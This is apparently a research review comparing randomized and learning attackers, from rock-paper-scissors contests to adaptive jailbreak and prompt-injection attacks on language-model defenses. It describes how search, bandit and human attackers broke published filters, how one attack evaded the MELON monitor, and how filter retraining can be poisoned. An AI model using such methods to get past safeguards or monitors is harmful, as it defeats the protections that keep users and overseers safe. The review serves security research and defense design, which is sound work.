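Finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is much harder than finding a good one. Deng and colleagues showed that finding the best plan amounts to steering a point through a space where each coordinate is the total reward of one of the learner's options. They left open how to compute the best path.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proved that no efficient algorithm can do this for every game against Hedge unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In some games, any efficient method will fall short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round. The proof turns a traveling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2 into a game against a Hedge learner.

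This gives an attacker who uses Hedge limited protection, because a defender needs only a profitable plan. Efficient methods also exist for some kinds of game. Assos and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm for games in which each side has two options, and work on auctions in which a seller facing a no-regret buyer can capture nearly all the value of the trade.

A defender may also not know what the attacker wants. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* that, in that case, the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal Stackelberg strategy against some mean-based learners can grow exponentially with the number of the optimizer's options. In many games, it grows only polynomially if the optimizer has sufficiently accurate advice, either from a simulator that predicts the learner's next mixed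 strategy or from a predicted table of the learner's payoffs. A defender who can run a copy of the attacker's program would have such a simulator.

Handina and colleagues proved that, in general, an optimizer can't guarantee both near-Stackelberg results when a predicted payoff table is accurate and no regret when it's wrong. A defender who relies on a model of the attacker therefore takes a risk, since the real attacker may behave differently.

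### Forty-three rock-paper-scissors programs

Repeated rock-paper-scissors is a convenient test of these ideas. The best mixed strategy is to pick each move a third of the time, and any other strategy can be exploited. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 bots from two programming contests and played every pair against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

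A bot's exploitability within the population is its average losing margin against the bot that did best against it. The random bot's figure was 1.2, compared with an average of 316.1 and a maximum of 1,000, which means losing every round. Its true exploitability is zero, so the 1.2 reflects chance variation between matches.

| Bot | How it plays | Average margin per match | Exploitability within the population |
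|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Chooses among many prediction methods | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| Iocaine Powder | Chooses among many prediction methods | 255.0 | 5.0 |
| RussRocker4 | Predicts moves from recent sequences | 172.3 | 529.8 |
| PiBot | Follows the digits of pi | 4.5 | 81.0 |
| RandBot | Chooses at random | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| FreqBot2 | Beats the opponent's most frequent move | −341.7 | 999.0 |
| CopyBot | Beats the opponent's last move | −475.3 | 997.0 |
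| RockBot | Always plays rock | −610.1 | 1,000.0 |

FreqBot2 and CopyBot both respond to their opponent's moves, but a suitable opponent beats them almost as thoroughly as it beats a bot that always plays rock. More surprisingly, RussRocker4 loses to one of the other bots by about 530 points per match, even though it does well on average. An attacker can therefore have good average results and still be seriously weak against a particular defender.

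The measure depends on which opponents are in the population. PiBot loses by only 81 points because none of the other bots is programmed with its sequence, but an opponent that was would win every round. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new programs to beat each bot, average exploitability rose from 316.1 to 420.3.

An opponent can predict a bot's moves better than chance without knowing its exact rule. The researchers trained a neural network on games among 30 of the bots, then tested it on games among the other 13. It predicted 55.7 percent of their moves, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. A defender might likewise predict a new attacker from experience with similar ones.

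Even so, the two best bots are hardly more exploitable within the population than the random bot, and they win by large margins. This is evidence against the general claim that learners lose to opponents who anticipate them. Well-designed learners can detect when their predictions stop working.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested four no-regret algorithms and found the same tradeoff. When the algorithms chose only among the three moves, they won by 48 to 67 points on average, with exploitability of 22 to 35. Running a separate learner for each combination of the two players' last moves raised the margins to 165–178 and exploitability to 48–91. Remembering two rounds instead of one hardly changed the margins but raised exploitability to 100–155. That version splits 1,000 rounds among 81 learners, about 12 each, which may be too few to learn much.

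The best design added simple rules to the list of options, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. With this design, the algorithms won by between 157 and 165 points, and their exploitability was only 16 to 24. An attacker could similarly randomize over both fixed attacks and a few rules for reacting to the defense.

### What random play costs

The random bot scores about zero against everyone, including RockBot. Of the 43 bots, 26 have a higher average margin. Subtracting exploitability from the average margin moves the random bot up to 17th, because many of the bots that win more on average also have opponents that beat them badly.

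Darse Billings, a researcher at the University of Alberta, organized the two contests, the International RoShamBo Programming Competitions, in 1999 and 2000. (RoShamBo is another name for rock-paper-scissors.) In *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999), a set of questions and answers written before the first contest, Billings refused to accept a random player as an entry and predicted that it would finish "in the middle of the pack" because it can't exploit weaker programs. He distinguished optimal play, which can't lose on average, from maximal play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses at the risk of being outthought.

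The contest rules made this difference matter. Every program played every other over 1,000 rounds, and a final margin of 50 points or less counted as a tie, according to *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* (Bédard-Couture and Kharma, 2019). A random player would tie about 95 percent of its matches under this rule. One ranking added up the points from all matches and another counted only wins, so a player that nearly always tied could not top either ranking. The organizers also told contestants that the field would include weak programs.

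Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won in 1999. It combines several ways of predicting the opponent, including counting moves and searching for earlier points where the recent history looked the same. For each prediction, it also accounts for the possibility that the opponent may anticipate its reply. If it predicts rock, the simple reply is paper, but an opponent who foresees paper will play scissors, so the reply to that is rock. The program tracks how well each method and each level of second-guessing would have done so far, and uses the one with the best record. Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, which extends the same idea, won in 2000. Iocaine Powder came third that year, although its code was public by then.

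These programs also use randomness. Iocaine Powder can fall back on random guessing when its predictions fail. Bédard-Couture and Kharma's own program plays randomly for the first 100 rounds and again whenever its best predictor isn't reliable enough. It came second in a test against some of the strongest programs from a later online contest. In that contest, according to RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, random players win about half their matches and tend to rank near the middle, while the top programs win 80 to 90 percent.

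Random play is also only as safe as its source of random numbers. Before the 1999 contest, Tim Dierks submitted an unofficial program called Nostradamus that worked out the state of the computer's random number generator. Billings announced that it scored 100 percent against the random player.

Attack mixtures can profit from some of a defender's mistakes. In the filter example, the coin-tosser's success rate rises from 50 to 100 percent if the defender forgets to turn the filter on. Rock-paper-scissors exaggerates one drawback of randomizing, because in that game a player who picks each move a third of the time gets the same average result however badly the opponent plays.

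## Fixed defenses, where adaptive attackers win

No mixture of attacks can beat the single best attack against a fixed defense, but an attacker still has to find that attack. In tests on language models, adaptive attackers have usually found good attacks quickly enough to beat both single fixed attacks and random choice among many.

### Twelve published defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model to resist known attacks, and four are filters that check text for signs of an attack. The other two rely on a secret. One asks a second model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of injected instructions. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near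 zero.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, choosing for each defense the kinds they expected to work best. Gradient methods use the model's internal values to estimate which changes in wording would help. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. Automated search keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model revise the promising ones. In the fourth kind, people devise the attacks themselves. All four repeat a loop of proposing candidates, scoring how the defended system reacts, and using the best ones to update the next proposals.

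Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, but the search attack reached 96 percent.

The next table shows AgentDojo results for two other models, with and without added defenses. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with AgentDojo. The search could make up to 800 queries per task, and the medians exclude tasks on which the search failed.

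| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
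| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (secret second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The template is a single attack, whereas the search could try hundreds, so the table doesn't show how a random mixture of many templates would have done with the same 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy among the search's attacks that was completely new to the literature or the internet. Someone could perhaps have assembled a mixture containing the same ideas. If so, the search helped mainly by choosing among those ideas and fitting them to each task.

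The search often needed little feedback. It proposes eight candidates at a time, so a median of 13 or 14 queries means the typical success came in the second batch. GPT-5 Mini was harder, with medians between 38 and 110 queries.

Knowing the defense also helped attackers. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, secret request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. On one model, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about MELON. When Nasr and colleagues gave it a full description, it found attacks that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

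Some fixed defenses leave an adaptive attacker almost no successful attacks to find. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the injections in their tests could not have worked against them. These defenses suit only a limited range of tasks.

### Human attackers

Human attackers did even better than the search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt and revise their attack. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both the participants and the search attacked, at least one participant succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. The fixed template succeeded on none of the contest's scenarios.

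The 100 percent figure pools the attempts of hundreds of people, whereas the search ran only once per combination. Only three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4 percent worked on any model. The contest is therefore good evidence that a large group of people who learn will get past the defenses, but weaker evidence that a typical person beats a program.

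### Random choice and learning with the same attacks

A fairer test gives the random attacker and the learner the same list of attacks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) did this with 70 known jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The random attacker chose one of the 70 jailbreaks uniformly at random for each harmful request. The learners practiced on about 9,000 requests, seeing only whether each jailbreak they tried worked, and then applied what they had learned to 1,239 new requests.

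One learner used EXP3, the randomized algorithm that estimates the results it didn't see. Another used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each jailbreak, picks a random value from each range and uses the jailbreak with the highest value. With one draw per request, EXP3 beat uniform random choice by about 27 percentage points and Thompson sampling beat it by about 37.

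EXP3 can cope with an opponent who changes the success rates in every round, but the models here were fixed, so being predictable couldn't hurt either EXP3 or Thompson sampling. Shukla and colleagues also set the models to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a jailbreak that worked on a request would always work on it. Thompson sampling is better suited to success rates that don't change, which may explain its lead.

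Learning was especially useful where the jailbreaks that usually work best failed. One jailbreak worked on an average of 73 percent of requests across the 15 models, but on only 6 percent against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Thompson sampling reached 49 percent on that model by finding less obvious jailbreaks. When Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 best jailbreaks from the list, EXP3 still succeeded about half the time, compared with about 20 percent for choosing uniformly at random.

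All the attackers did better with more draws per request. With five draws, the best average success rate was 97 percent, and the learners' advantage over uniform choice was smaller than with one draw.

The learners' success rates dropped significantly when they started on the 1,239 test requests without prior practice, which allowed only about 18 tries for each of the 70 jailbreaks. By the formula given earlier, EXP3's expected shortfall from the best jailbreak could be as large as 69 percentage points per attempt over the test requests, compared with 26 points over the 9,036 practice requests.

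But the attacker doesn't always have to practice on the target. When EXP3 practiced on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and then attacked the 27-billion version, it succeeded 87 percent of the time, two points less than when it practiced on the target itself. An attacker with access to a similar model could therefore learn out of the defender's sight. The practice model can even come from a different developer. After practicing on Llama 3.3 70B, EXP3 succeeded 88 percent of the time against the same 27-billion Gemma model. After practicing on a small Llama model, however, it succeeded only 21 percent of the time against Grok, a commercial model with additional input filters.

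*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a much larger set of attacks. It started from WildTeaming, a method that randomly picks one of about 50,000 harmful requests and one or more of about 13,000 jailbreak tactics, then has a language model combine them into an attack. The paper's own method adds a small neural network that picks the most promising of 500 random combinations before each attempt and learns from the result. The paper tested a version that explores widely and an aggressive version that stays closer to what has worked. Each method made 10,000 attempts per model.

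| Target model | Random combination | Learner that explores widely | Aggressive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

These are success rates per attempt, so the learners had no advantage in the number of tries. But they chose the harmful request as well as the tactic, so they could raise their success rates by asking for things the model was less likely to refuse. Zymet and colleagues found that the aggressive learner narrowed its range of requests but hardly narrowed its range of tactics, which suggests that easier requests account for part of its lead.

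In another test, they fixed the request and let the trained network choose only the tactic. Within 150 attempts per request, the network succeeded on 93.4 percent of 400 requests against Llama 3 70B. This compares well with other published methods, but the paper reports no result for random combination under the same conditions.

The aggressive learner's successful attacks were also more alike than those of random combination. Against Llama 3 70B, the other learner's attacks were about as varied as random combination's, and it succeeded with 1,321 different requests, compared with 864. Learning doesn't always reduce variety, although it often does when the attacker optimizes only for success.

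### Separating learning from extra attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an agent to reveal a password or accept a research paper because of a forged review score. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see what happened in earlier ones, while the defending model started every round with no memory. Depending on the defending model, attackers succeeded in 0 to 1 percent of battles in the first round and in 7.9 to 16.8 percent within 15 rounds.

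Repetition alone could explain much of this increase. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which all attackers had 15 attempts per battle but only some could see their earlier attempts. Those who could won 13 of 36 battles, and those who couldn't won none. The test is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

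The main results also show how much an attacker can lose by choosing at random among attacking models. Jain and colleagues used the three attackers equally often, which gives the same average as picking one at random for each battle. The best single attacker did better against every defender:

| Defending model | Average of three attackers | Best single attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 14.3% |
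| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 22.9% |

The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the right-hand column shows the best attacker, chosen with hindsight. Together, the three attackers found more distinct successful attacks than any one of them alone, but they used three times as many battles.

An attack that took many rounds to find can be reused afterwards as a simple attack. Jain and colleagues replayed the exact inputs from 62 successful battles. The inputs worked again in 67 percent of trials on the same model, but in only 12 percent on the other two models. A mixture of attacks collected from other models could therefore be much weaker than their success on those models suggests.

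Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, compared learning with repeated sampling at a fixed budget of 120 prompts per harmful request. In repeated sampling, the baseline, an unchanged attacking model writes all 120 prompts, and the attack succeeds if any of them works. The learning method writes the prompts in small groups and adjusts the attacking model's weights after each group to make prompts like the most successful ones more likely. It resets the weights for each new request.

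The success rate rose from 55.9 to 72.4 percent on average, and by between 9 and 23 points in each of the 12 combinations of four target models and three starting attackers. Hu and colleagues tried larger budgets in one combination, and there the unchanged attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts to do as well. They used the same classifier to guide the training and judge the final results, which could have favored the learner, but the learner stayed ahead when they used a different judge on part of the data.

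The baseline in this experiment is close to a randomized mixture, because it draws every prompt with the same probabilities and ignores the results. It lost to the new method but easily beat two older attackers that learn, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and PAIR. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing the target's reply. With the same budget, Tree of Attacks with Pruning averaged about 15 percent and PAIR about 14 percent, and both did worse than the baseline in all 12 combinations.

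So random sampling can beat an adaptive attacker even on a fixed defense, if the adaptive attacker learns badly. PAIR and Tree of Attacks show the attacking model its earlier attempts instead of updating its weights. Hu and colleagues used an attacking model with only 7 billion parameters, which may be too small to learn much from those attempts. The much larger models in the benchmark from Jain and colleagues evidently could learn from them, since they won battles only when they could see their history.

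Updating the weights doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In the combination that Hu and colleagues studied most closely, the unchanged attacker succeeded on 49 percent of requests and the full method on 66 percent. When they stopped reusing the best earlier prompts, the method's success rate fell to 46 percent. When they used a more standard training rule, which rewards every above-average prompt instead of concentrating on the best ones, it reached 50 percent.

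### Attackers in simulated networks

Researchers also study attackers that learn in simulated computer networks. The attacker moves from machine to machine toward a target, while a defending program looks for intrusions, repairs machines and sets up decoys. Many of these studies use the simulator from the second CAGE Challenge, a public contest for automated defenders. The simulator comes with two scripted attackers. BLine heads straight for a critical server, and Meander takes over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next.

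Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained attackers against two strong, fixed defenders. Neither of the two scripted attackers disrupted the critical server, but a trained attacker with the same set of actions disrupted it 66 percent of the time against the defender that had won the contest.

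The trained attacker never got past the other defender in the original network. It succeeded only when the researchers added new actions, such as an exploit that is harder to detect. With these, the attacker disrupted the server between 43 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the actions available.

These attackers also needed a carefully designed reward for each stage of the attack. An attacker trained with the simulator's standard reward disrupted the server only 3 percent of the time against the contest winner and never against the other defender in the original network.

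*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained attacker with three simple ones in a different simulator. One simple attacker picks its next step at random, and the other two search the network in a systematic order. The score subtracts a point for every failed or unnecessary step. On networks it hadn't seen during training, the trained attacker averaged −301, compared with −736 for the random attacker and −717 and −797 for the systematic ones.

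Nyberg and colleagues then trained defenders against the three simple attackers. These defenders did significantly worse against the trained attacker, which also reached more of its goals on average than any other attacker. It tended to take a route through software vulnerabilities that was faster and triggered fewer alerts.

An earlier study, *Beyond CAGE* (2022), seems to point the other way. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues trained six defenders against the scripted attackers from the CAGE simulator, then tested them against a randomized version of Meander. The original Meander never attacks a machine again after taking it over, but the randomized version picks its targets at random from all the machines it knows about, so it wastes many turns on machines it already controls. In the table, a score closer to zero is better for the defender.

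| Defender | Against Meander | Against randomized Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five groups of models | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Vote among seven models | −19.8 | −26.3 |
| One model, trained in stages | −18.2 | −24.7 |
| One model, trained in stages, with learned action encoding | −24.3 | −27.0 |
| One model, with tuned settings | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Two-level model that picks an action, then a machine | −57.9 | −42.1 |
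| Untrained: restores machines after alerts | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Untrained: acts at random | −566.4 | −428.2 |
| Untrained: does nothing | −972.4 | −794.0 |

The randomized attacker is less efficient than the original, since all three untrained defenders did better against it. Yet five of the six trained defenders did worse, by 11 to 65 percent. Wolk and colleagues think this is because the randomized attacker is less predictable and takes paths the defenders hadn't seen in training. For example, it can retake machines the defender has repaired, which the original could not.

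The studies are compatible because a trained defender is best at stopping the attacks it trained on. A random change to one of those attacks sometimes exposes a weakness, while an attacker trained against that defender searches for weaknesses and keeps exploiting the ones it finds. Wolk and colleagues tested no learning attacker, so their results don't suggest that randomizing is better than learning. They suspected that an untested strategy might be even more effective than the random one, and Potteiger and colleagues later found very effective strategies against a defender from the same contest.

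Novelty may also have mattered more than randomness. In the study by Nyberg and colleagues, the random attacker had no such advantage over the trained one, but the defenders had practiced against the random attacker. Wolk and colleagues changed the randomness and the available paths at the same time, so we can't determine from their experiment how much each contributed.

### Free feedback and cheap failures

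These tests favored attackers that learn, because the defense usually stayed the same however long the attacker studied it. Potteiger and colleagues, for example, let each attacker train over 12,500 simulated attacks on one unchanging defender. The defender could repair machines and set decoys during an attack, but it did not learn from one attack to the next.

Nasr and colleagues also gave their search attack the filters' confidence scores, which showed when a failed attempt had come close. A real attacker might see only a refusal, or nothing at all.

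In these studies, failed attempts had few consequences for the attacker. Zymet and colleagues' random method failed more than 9,000 times against Llama 3 70B without anyone closing an account or investigating. The attacker in the MAL simulator lost a point for each failed step but could always continue. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard that would be. Their success rates therefore don't measure what an attacker could achieve in a few monitored attempts.

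Two of the studies also tested defenses that can change. Jain and colleagues gave the defending model a memory of earlier rounds, and the attacker succeeded in 31 percent of 54 battles, down from 57 percent. Its success rate fell to 15 percent when they also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. Potteiger and colleagues retrained one of their defenders against the attacker that had learned to beat it. The attacker's success rate then dropped from 71 to 8 percent in the network with the stealthier exploit, and to zero in the other networks. Neither study tested a randomized mixture against the changed defense.

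## Defenses that respond to attacks

Responding defenses change in response to earlier attacks. Some flag queries that closely resemble earlier ones, since an attacker searching for a working attack often sends many near-copies of the same input. Others retrain on observed attacks or turn them into written rules. Still others count suspicious attempts and close the account or end the session when there are too many.

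Flagging near-copies and closing accounts make trial and error harder, so they mainly hurt attackers who learn. Retraining blocks attacks that have already worked, which can hurt an attacker with a fixed list just as much as one who learns.

### Five families and one block

In a variant of the earlier example, the attacker has five families of similar attacks instead of five single attacks, and the defender can block one family at a time. The defender starts with no block and then always blocks the family the attacker used most recently.

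An attacker who keeps repeating the attack that first succeeded fails from the second attempt on. An attacker who picks an attack family uniformly at random still succeeds 80 percent of the time, and one who knows the defender's rule can succeed every time by rotating through the families. But a defender who notices the rotation can block the next family in advance, which reduces the attacker's success rate to zero.

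The table gives long-run success rates.

| Attacker | Defender blocks the last family used | Defender has worked out the attacker's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats its first success | 0% | 0% |
| Repeats a success, moves to the next family after a failure | 50% | 0% |
| Rotates in a fixed order | 100% | 0% |
| Picks at random from all five | 80% | 80% |
| Picks at random from the four it didn't just use | 100% | 75% |

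The attacker in the last row reacts to the defense and also randomizes. It gains 20 points against the naive defender compared with an attacker that chooses among all five families, and risks losing only 5 against a clever one.

A defender can learn an attacker's probabilities by counting how often each attack family is used. *Fictitious Play with Time-Invariant Frequency Update for Network Security* (2010) notes that a player who keeps replying to the observed frequencies will converge on the best reply to any fixed mixture. If an attacker uses one family 40 percent of the time, a defender who keeps count will therefore eventually limit the attacker's success rate to 60 percent. Counting doesn't help if the attacker uses every family equally often. *Adversarial Online Learning with Variable Plays in the Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2021) likewise gives 1/N as the value of the game for a learning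 defender who searches N places for an attacker.

A defender who follows the counts mechanically is also predictable. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of attacks that repeatedly misleads such a defender, making the defender's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Detecting the search for an attack

To fool an image classifier without access to its weights, an attacker usually sends it thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each image separately. Their defense stores each account's recent queries and measures the average distance between a new query and the most similar earlier ones. If the distance falls below a threshold, the defender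 cancels the account. The defender can also wait for a random number of further queries before cancelling, so that the attacker doesn't know which query was detected. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the defense would flag only 0.1 percent of ordinary images.

The defense was measured by how many accounts an attacker would need, assuming that each account requires something such as a valid credit card or phone number. It easily detected the search attacks of the time, and it remained effective against attackers who knew about it and disguised their queries.

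A defense that looks for repeated or similar inputs can't detect an attack that someone prepared offline, for example on a similar model, and sent only once. This gives simple attacks an advantage unrelated to unpredictability. A randomized mixture has this advantage only if the attacker doesn't keep sending the same few inputs.

Canceling accounts also does little to stop attackers who can open new ones cheaply. A later defense, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with recent queries from all accounts and rejects near-copies. Its developers reported that none of the search attacks they tried succeeded. Blacklight clears its records about once a day, but its developers estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset.

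Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that these defenses were much weaker than they had seemed. Their method, OARS, adapts existing search attacks to the defense they face. It raised the best attacks' success rates from almost zero to almost 100 percent against four such defenses, including Blacklight and the one from Chen and colleagues, even though the defenses stayed active throughout. Several modified versions of the defenses did little better.

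These defenses reacted to every query, but they followed a fixed rule, like the defender who always blocks the attack family used last. An attacker who learns can exploit such a rule even when it takes past attacks into account.

A newer defense makes its rule harder to learn by adding secret randomness to the way it compares images. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested it against two attacks enhanced with OARS, using 20 images from each of two standard collections. Neither attack succeeded on any image within 50,000 queries, whereas the same kinds of attack need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries when there is no defense. They add that OARS can still produce images that fool the classifier, but only by distorting them so heavily that the attack no longer serves its purpose.

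The test used only 20 images, so an attack with a true success rate of 14 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of failing on all of them. OARS also did much worse against Blacklight here than Feng and colleagues had reported. Its success rates were 0 percent on one collection and 35 and 55 percent on the other. The new defense may therefore have faced a weaker version of the attack.

Defenses of this kind also have to avoid flagging innocent users who send similar queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved an upper limit on the share of attack queries that such a defense can catch at a given rate of false alarms. In their experiments, catching more attacks always meant flagging more innocent queries. Lee and colleagues reduce false alarms by also checking whether the classifier's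 confidence changes steadily over a series of similar images, as it does when an attacker is getting closer to causing a mistake. Blacklight's standard settings flagged nearly every series of security-camera stills as an attack, while Lee and colleagues' defense flagged none.

### Retraining on observed attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. It used six known strategies, such as writing a request in a cipher or gradually steering a conversation toward a forbidden topic. For each strategy, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks, aimed at other harmful requests. The best of five methods then trained an input filter on these imitations and ordinary user messages.

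After one example of each strategy, this method cut the average success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds as the examples. For variants of those strategies that were not among the examples, such as Morse code when the examples used other ciphers, it cut the rate more than 15-fold. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12 percent of the time without the imitations and 1.3 percent with the full set. The filter refused ordinary messages only slightly more often than before.

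Peng and colleagues did not test attack strategies that were entirely absent from the examples. They also caution that the approach suits misuse in which each failure does little harm. If a single answer could be catastrophic, fixing the defense afterwards would be too late.

Their target models are now old, but the approach has spread. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses it in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which protect some of its more capable models. Like an attacker who learns, such a defense can be misled. By poisoning 1 percent of the training data, Huang and colleagues made the filter block up to 100 percent of a targeted class of harmless messages, or miss up to 96 percent of jailbreaks.

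Later systems automate more of the work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learned to block all attacks from a set of jailbreak methods within a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a filter that the security company Sangfor runs in production. It adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In its first two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that regularly searches for new papers on jailbreaks and adds their attacks to its records. It could therefore recognize an attack that nobody has yet tried on it, which would put an attacker whose mixture comes from published work at a disadvantage.

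Waiting for attacks doesn't necessarily put a defender at a great disadvantage. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) proves a limit on how much worse a defender can do by learning only from past attacks than by using the best defense planned in advance. The limit holds even if the attacker chooses where to attack after seeing how the defender has divided its resources.

Experiments with attackers that learn have given mixed results. *Self-Evolving Defense* uses a language model to review what an agent did in each task. If the agent caused harm, the system writes a rule about what to check next time, and it gives the agent the most relevant rules before later tasks. The defense was tested on a DeepSeek model against two attack programs that refine their prompts. It reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on harmful requests from 98 to 17.8 percent and X-Teaming's from 50 to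 7.8 percent.

Another test compared frozen and updating rules on a different model. X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4 percent of requests with no defense, 13.4 percent when the researchers froze the rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4 percent when the rules kept updating. Most of the reduction therefore came from rules learned during the first 100 requests. Le and colleagues, who built the system, warn that it may be less effective against attacks very different from those it has encountered.

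*NetGuise* (2026) studies programs that attack a censor's classifier by disguising internet traffic. Both sides retrained between rounds, with the attacker training against the latest version of the classifier each time. The attacker gained on the defender, whose benefit from retraining fell from 19.6 percent in the first round to 3.3 percent in the fourth.

### Whether a mixture slows the defender down

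A mixture spreads its attempts over several attack families, so the defender collects examples of each family more slowly but sees every family early on. Which effect matters more depends on how many examples the defender needs.

Suppose the defender retrains every night and permanently blocks any attack family it has enough examples of. An attacker with five families makes 20 attempts a day for five days. One strategy is to use a single family until it fails, then move to the next. The other is to pick at random from all five. The table shows how many of the 100 attempts succeed under each strategy.

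| Examples the defender needs | One family until it fails | Random choice among five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | About 20 |
| 30 | 98 | Almost always 100 |

With the mixture, the defender has a 94 percent chance of seeing all five families by the first night. If one example is enough to block a family, almost nothing works after that. An attacker who uses one family at a time keeps the others in reserve and loses only one attempt each morning.

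A defender that needs 30 examples of a family before retraining never retrains against the mixture, which produces only about 20 of each family in five days. The adaptive attacker does almost as well but fails twice, each time discovering that a family no longer works. Those two failures could matter a great deal to an attacker who must avoid being caught.

Rotating through the attacks in a fixed order would work just as well here as choosing them at random, because the defender isn't trying to predict the next attack.

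Real defenses have both kinds of threshold. Peng and colleagues' main result is for a defender who has seen one example of each of the six strategies, and a mixture would soon provide those examples. The system from Ming and colleagues needs at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique before it begins. But those examples can also come from the company's own red team, customers, research papers and security forums, so an attacker can't count on staying below the threshold.

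Families that share a weakness may count as one here, since examples of one can help the defender block the others.

### Ending a session after repeated flags

The security company Lakera runs an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players and used them to test a simple defense that responds to attacks by ending the session after a set number of flagged prompts.

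The analysis focused on the hardest cases, attacks that got past every defense when prompts were judged one at a time. The strongest defense combined a search for forbidden words, a second model that looked for malicious behavior, and detailed instructions to protect the password. If it had ended the session after three flags, it would have stopped 75 percent of these attacks. It still wouldn't have recognized the final prompt, but it would have flagged enough of the player's earlier attempts to end the session first.

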